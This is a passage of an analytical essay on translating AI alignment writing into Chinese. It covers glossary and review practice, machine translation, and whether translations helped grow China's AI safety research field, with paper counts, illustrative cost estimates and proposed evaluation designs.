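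Bostrom and the writer Vernor Vinge each appear under two Chinese names, and decision theory is translated in two ways. A reader following up the references could search for two people where there is only one.

### Four checks

A glossary would have fixed the duplicate names. It should give one approved Chinese term for each English one, along with the renderings that the team rejected and why. It needn't be long. The organiser of a German translation project in 2022 thought that about 25 terms were enough. That project also held a small competition for the best German word for "longtermism" and surveyed the public about it. In Chinese, Ji and colleagues put the English in brackets after the Chinese term, which is a useful habit. For example, writing 友好 (Friendly) would have preserved Yudkowsky's capital letter.

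Translators should normally work into their native language, as a commenter told Rose and Waldmann. Another commenter wanted only trained translators to do the work. Rose replied that a bilingual person can often recognise a bad translation without being able to produce a good one, and that this ability matters most for someone who supervises professionals.

Open Philanthropy had some evidence on this from an intern, Guille Costa, who supervised a few professional translators and a few bilingual members of the EA community in translating texts into Portuguese. Costa then judged the translations without knowing who had produced them, and found the best work from each group about equally good. Rose and Waldmann warned that this is weak evidence because the sample was small and there was only one judge. The comparison was also between the best translations, so it doesn't show how well a typical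 volunteer translates. The result may not carry over to Chinese either, since Chinese is much further from English than Portuguese is.

A group translating EA texts into Russian had a worse experience. Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a test passage, and the group eventually hired two people from the EA and LessWrong communities. The test result probably reflects the weakness of the applicants more than the quality of the software, since the best Russian translators were already under contract to large publishers. The two groups' experiences are compatible, since a project can find good translators inside or outside the community but has to test many people to find them.

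The Russian group also noticed that most people miss a serious mistake if the sentence reads well. So the second reader has to know the subject and compare the translation with the English line by line. Someone reading only the Chinese would notice the headscarves but might accept "this daunting problem".

Translators can then test whether the explanation works by trying it on target readers. For the passage from Russell, they can ask whether the machine would be safer if engineers made it completely certain of its goal. Readers who say yes have mistaken the uncertainty for a defect. This question is more useful than asking whether the text was clear, because people who have misunderstood it may still find it clear.

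Some texts need more checking than others. Rose wanted translations to convey the ideas accurately but didn't think they had to read as if originally written in the target language, since the extra polish would take time. That seems right for course readings, but a definition that other Chinese authors will copy needs more care, because its wording will be hard to change once it is widely used.

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy ended its grants to part-time translators, after about 40 grants totalling some $950,000, and asked instead for full-time organisers who would hire translators and check their work. It gave limited staff time as the reason, not poor translations.

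### Machine translation and MIRI's book

By 2025 MIRI was much more careful about translation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. MIRI was also preparing 150,000 to 300,000 words of online material to go with the book. No foreign publisher would arrange the website's translation, so MIRI advertised for professionals and second readers in eight languages.

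MIRI decided not to rely on language models alone because it didn't want to send thousands of readers to hundreds of pages that it could not check and might not agree with. Professional translators could use a model to work faster, provided that several skilled people compared the result with the original. MIRI was therefore mainly concerned about who would vouch for the text, and a better model doesn't fully resolve that concern.

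Simplified Chinese, the written form used on the mainland, was one of the eight languages. MIRI was asking for help in languages the book was due to appear in, so a Chinese edition was probably planned, but a mainland release is unconfirmed. If a mainland publisher does release one, translating the website will matter too, because MIRI expected foreign publishers to refuse to print links to an English-only site.

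The Google Translate result dates from 2022, and models have improved a lot since. No public test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how well they translate alignment writing into Chinese, so a project should run its own. It could give the same three pages to a current model, a professional translator, and a professional who edits the model's draft, then have a Chinese alignment researcher mark the errors without knowing how each translation was made. The German project ran a rough version of this test in 2022 and found the edited machine draft much better than the raw one. The gap may well be smaller now, and if it is, most of the budget should go to the second reader.

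### Translating or writing afresh

Even a literal translator has to adapt some things. The newsletter Modality Irrealis, by a Chinese-to-English translator, gives the example of 慢慢地走過來, "walked over slowly", which might become "trudged over" because English readers dislike too many adverbs. "Trudged" adds tiredness that the Chinese doesn't mention. That is fine in a story, but a similar addition in a technical text could change a claim.

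The Chinese subtitles to a talk by Russell, reproduced on the language-learning site VoiceTube, contain a good adaptation and a bad one within a minute. Russell describes a "Holy Cow" moment, which the subtitles translate as 我的媽呀 (wǒ de mā ya), roughly "oh my mother!", a natural expression of surprise. Russell then says that the real world is "a lot less visible" than a Go board, meaning that a machine cannot see everything that matters. The subtitles translate this as less 黑白分明 (hēibái fēnmíng), or "black and white". This is a clever play on the colour of the stones, but it changes a point about missing information into one about things not being clear-cut. The subtitles credit both a translator and a reviewer, so having a reviewer does not always prevent such errors.

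Chinese researchers have since written the kind of new text that Todd wanted and Moss distrusted. In *大语言模型对齐*, Xiong (2023) starts from two Western arguments, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and that systems with very different goals would still seek similar means, such as resources. Xiong concludes in the English abstract that capability and alignment must be deeply coupled, and in the Chinese abstract calls for 智善结合 (zhì shàn jiéhé), "joining intelligence and goodness".

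The Chinese phrase is short and memorable, and it doesn't sound imported. But it makes alignment sound like virtue, and a system that faithfully follows its user's intentions could still help a bad user do harm. Using the phrase alone would be riskier, but Xiong keeps the technical arguments alongside it, so a careful reader can recover what it leaves out.

Writing a new text used to take far more work than translating one, but that is changing. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Hello, AI* (2026) is a Chinese introduction to AI with fourteen chapters and a glossary of 110 terms. The model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text on 2 September 2026, the day of its public release, and Zhu Yanmin, the professor who teaches the course, reviewed and approved it. A similar introduction to alignment, with Chinese examples throughout, would now take little work to draft.

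Chinese readers who want to know what Russell thinks need a translation of his work. Definitions, principles and experimental results should stay close to the original, so that Chinese and English researchers know they are discussing the same thing. For introductions, examples and exercises, it is better to have a Chinese researcher write new text, put their name on it, and correct the mistakes readers find.

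## Finding out whether translation produced researchers

Even an accurate translation adds a researcher to the field only if someone reads it, becomes interested enough to join a course or discussion group, and then finds a supervisor or employer who will support the work.

Public figures for the Chinese translations are missing at nearly every step, including book sales, course enrolments and attendance at Concordia's lectures. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe their group as one of the largest AI safety communities in China and write that its students are often employees of AI laboratories, but don't say how many students it has. Nobody seems to have tracked what readers or students did afterwards. The only figures on later research are counts of published papers, which don't show why researchers took up the subject.

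The most detailed evidence on readers concerns newer texts. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a GovAI fellow analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, threads about an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had nearly 280,000 views. A popular technology account summarised that essay the day after it appeared, and a financial news site published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

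None of this required deliberate outreach. A funder who pays to translate a famous essay may therefore be buying a translation that Chinese media would produce for free, though with some cuts. News sites are much less likely to translate course readings and exercises, so funding probably makes more difference there.

### The case that it produced nothing

In April 2023, Lao Mein saw no researchers coming out of efforts to build the field in China. Chinese members of the EA movement had been working on it for more than five years, Lao Mein wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, "and I see no field". Lao Mein expected to see none after another five years if nothing changed. The Chinese forums mostly repeated or translated Western ideas, and few people could deal with both Western EA and Chinese engineers.

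Lao Mein thought EA itself was a handicap. In this account, many Chinese people find it childish to go to college to change the world, and they look down on volunteering because they assume that anyone whose work is valuable would be paid for it. An engineer who first hears of alignment from an altruistic movement may stop listening before the technical problem comes up.

Lao Mein's co-workers were more receptive to AI risk. They usually found it interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, but then they went back to their tasks. Lao Mein therefore wanted to hire people to do technical alignment work, arguing that good salaries would give the subject prestige and that ten graduates doing research in Shanghai would build more of a field than ten expatriates promoting it in Beijing. If that is right, these engineers have already heard enough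 about the problem, and another translated book won't get them to work on it.

One commenter replied that the post contained very little argument and almost no evidence, such as links to Chinese newspapers. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, thought it unfair to say that the organisers were just hoping for a field, since EA had been much less mainstream five years earlier even in the US. This commenter had recently given an interview about AI safety to the Chinese magazine 三联生活周刊 (Sānlián Shēnghuó Zhōukān). The interview got more than 100,000 views and only positive comments on the messaging app WeChat, and a few people contacted the commenter afterwards.

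The complaint about evidence is fair. The interview is a weaker reply, because Lao Mein had agreed that Chinese people were generally receptive to AI safety and doubted only that they would work on it. If "a few" means five, about one view in 20,000 led to a message, and sending a message is a much smaller step than starting a research career.

### What the paper counts measure

Chinese safety research has grown a lot since Lao Mein's post. The best-known counts come from Concordia AI, which published *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) in May of that year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main figures from the report's July 2026 edition.

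| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 on average | 13, under a looser definition |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 on average | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | No comparable figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 in the July 2026 edition |

The last two rows each cover a single month, and those months could be unusual. But The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a July 2026 trip, also gives a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year, based on Concordia's database.

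For the 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. A group was "key" if at least one member was among the last two or three authors on at least three of these papers, since those authors probably guided the work. This criterion was much stricter than the one used in 2023, so the fall from 13 key groups to 11 doesn't mean that the field shrank. Concordia dropped five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

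Counts of safety papers are a poor measure of how many alignment researchers there are. They include work on watermarks, deepfake detection and attacks that get past a model's safeguards. One professor can supervise ten papers, and a student can contribute to one and never return to the subject. Research on large models has also grown overall, so the number of safety papers would have risen between 2023 and 2026 even if Chinese researchers had kept the share of that research devoted to safety constant.

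Concordia also has a stake in the result, because it set out to help build this field. Its clients include DeepSeek, which commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee agreed in advance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Concordia also wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Lab. That lab co-authored about one in ten of the papers in the 2026 edition. But the bias is probably small, because anyone can check the entries in Concordia's published database, and Concordia also publishes unwelcome results, such as lower safety scores for China's mostly open-weight models than for the mostly American closed ones.

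Safety practice at companies looks much weaker than the paper counts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. The two are raising money to address this shortage, so they have a reason to emphasize it.

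Lao Mein's claim that there was "no field" is now out of date, but the point about salaries has held up well. Of the 28 key groups in 2026, 20 are at universities, where people have paid posts. Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay, summarised by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers outside universities have few full-time jobs and "basically no money".

### Other reasons the field grew

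Translation was at most one of several causes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in international discussions of AI safety. It starts with a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI by the late 2010s, before 《AI新生》 came out.

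International contacts then made the subject more respectable. In 2023 prominent Chinese scientists signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and China took part in the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. After that, a student choosing a thesis topic had good career reasons to pick safety, whether or not they had read Russell's book.

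Regulation also created safety work. Singer and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to evaluate safety and security, mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of answers. An engineer who learns to stop users from getting around a political filter can use the same skill to stop them from getting instructions for a chemical weapon. Some of the growth in safety papers may therefore come from people who started by working on political filters.

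ChatGPT is probably the strongest rival explanation for the steep growth in papers, which came after its release in November 2022. It gave researchers a capable kind of system to study and made the risks easier to imagine. 《AI新生》 had been on sale for more than two years when ChatGPT came out, but the book could still have contributed, since an undergraduate who read it in 2020 might well publish a first paper in 2024.

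Much of the influence from abroad also arrives in English. When Tsinghua opened a safety hub in July 2026, the research on show credited Western organisations such as Apollo Research and METR, which both test advanced models. Speakers said they wanted the hub to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and a similar centre in London. The Cognitive Revolution also reports that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American discussions of AI safety and write a daily summary. Western ideas have reached Chinese researchers, but that doesn't show that anyone needed a published translation.

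### What researchers themselves say

Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese alignment researchers about what drew them to the field. Their papers show which works they use, but not which works led them to study alignment. For example, *R²AI*, a 2025 paper supervised by Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, cites a Western research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI in its opening paragraph, but Zhou's team may have found that work long after deciding to study safety.

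People can also do this research without sharing the culture around the English canon. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and whether they read "AI 2027", a well-known American scenario. The professor said no to both, thought "AI 2027" too political, and wondered whether Americans really compared such estimates.

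Some people start to worry about AI because of their own work. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post in Chinese that went viral. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that lets a model run efficiently on its chips, and expected AI to write them equally well within a year. Zhang (2026) translates passages from the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, in which Liu describes feeling forced to join a "cruel arms race" and fears that a few companies will control the best AI. Liu is mainly concerned with who controls AI rather than how to align it, but the post shows that an engineer can reach a wide Chinese audience on the dangers of AI without a translator.

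Newcomers can now read about alignment in texts first written in Chinese. Xiong's 2023 survey covers the technical field. Zhou gave a speech in 2024 on the "45-degree line", the principle that safety should rise in step with capability, and many people in Chinese AI have since adopted it. ChinAI has also translated the state research institute's report on AI safety and security from Chinese into English.

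These texts make it harder to tell whether the translations helped produce researchers. A student may learn Russell's argument from a Chinese survey and never open 《AI新生》, the Chinese edition of his book. The translation still had an effect if the survey's author learned the argument from it, but not if the author read Russell in English, and the student's account would be the same in both cases.

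### What one more researcher might cost

Open Philanthropy's programme made roughly 40 translation grants totalling about $950,000, an average of about $23,750 each. As far as is known, the grants paid for work in languages other than Chinese, and they covered EA and other global risks as well as alignment, so the average is only a rough guide to what a Chinese project would cost.

The most important number is the translation's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a grant of average size pays for translating a set of course readings into Chinese. All the following figures are invented. The readings reach 5,000 people, 2% of them (100) join a course, and 5% of those (5) become alignment researchers. The table shows how the cost per additional researcher changes with the share of those five who would have become researchers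 anyway.

| Would have done so anyway | Added researchers | Cost of each, translation only | Cost of each, if the course also costs $500 a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $4,750 | $14,750 |
| 80% | 1 | $23,750 | $73,750 |
| 95% | 0.25 | $95,000 | $295,000 |

A quarter of a researcher means that it takes four such grants to add one. The cost per added researcher is twenty times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, and the difference comes entirely from a share that nobody has measured. That share could easily be 95% for Chinese graduate students who read English well.

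Lao Mein thought $50,000 to $100,000 a year would be high pay for someone with a PhD in the field. In the first two rows, translation costs less per added researcher than one year of such a salary. In those cases, a funder has more reason to worry about whether jobs will be available than about the price of translation, because without jobs translation adds no researchers.

### Evaluations that could work

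A commenter asked Rose and Waldmann whether Open Philanthropy would choose some languages at random and delay their funding by a year or two, so that it could compare languages with and without translations. Rose declined because the drawbacks of waiting were too great, there were too few languages, and language communities differ in too many other ways. Rose expected the funder to learn enough about the individual grants to judge them without an experiment.

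Rose was right about languages. With 13 on the list, one lively group of students in Warsaw could decide the result. The design wouldn't work at all for China, because mainland China is a single case with nothing to compare it with.

An organiser could still randomise people within China. Applicants to a course could agree to a lottery in which half get the readings in Chinese and half get them in English. Both groups would have the same discussion sessions in Chinese. The English group should be free to translate the readings with a chatbot, because students would do that if nobody paid for a translation.

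Such a trial would have to measure something that happens soon and often. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other would eventually become researchers, the organiser would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is far more than most courses can take. If 50% of one group and 75% of the other would finish the course, about 55 in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The trial would show whether Chinese readings help people learn, but the organiser would have to follow participants for longer to find out whether they go on to do research.

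Asking current researchers how they entered the field would cost less. The database lists 28 key groups, few enough to contact them all. The interviewer should talk to students and young staff as well as professors, and should ask what first interested them before mentioning any book. People tend to remember a striking book and forget a scholarship, so for any book that comes up, the interviewer should also ask when they read it, in which language, and what they would have worked on without it.

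A new translation project could collect most of what it needs from the start:

- **Readers:** copies sold or downloaded, and how people found the text.
- **Course applicants:** what they had already read, in which language, and whether they were already planning to work on safety.
- **Students:** how many finished, and how well they understood the main ideas before and after.
- **Careers:** what they were doing one, three and five years later, with the same questions put to applicants who narrowly missed a place.
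- **Costs:** everything spent, including unpaid hours and the time of discussion leaders.

The rejected applicants provide the best estimate of what the students would have done without the course, though the comparison is imperfect because the organiser presumably accepted the more promising people.

A foreign funder could not simply send its own researchers to China to run this study. Foreign non-profits must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. A Chinese university would be better placed to run the study, and could keep participants' names from the funder. The funder could help design it, and may soon have the right staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was recruiting grantmakers with a background in China in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety,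 Huh?*.
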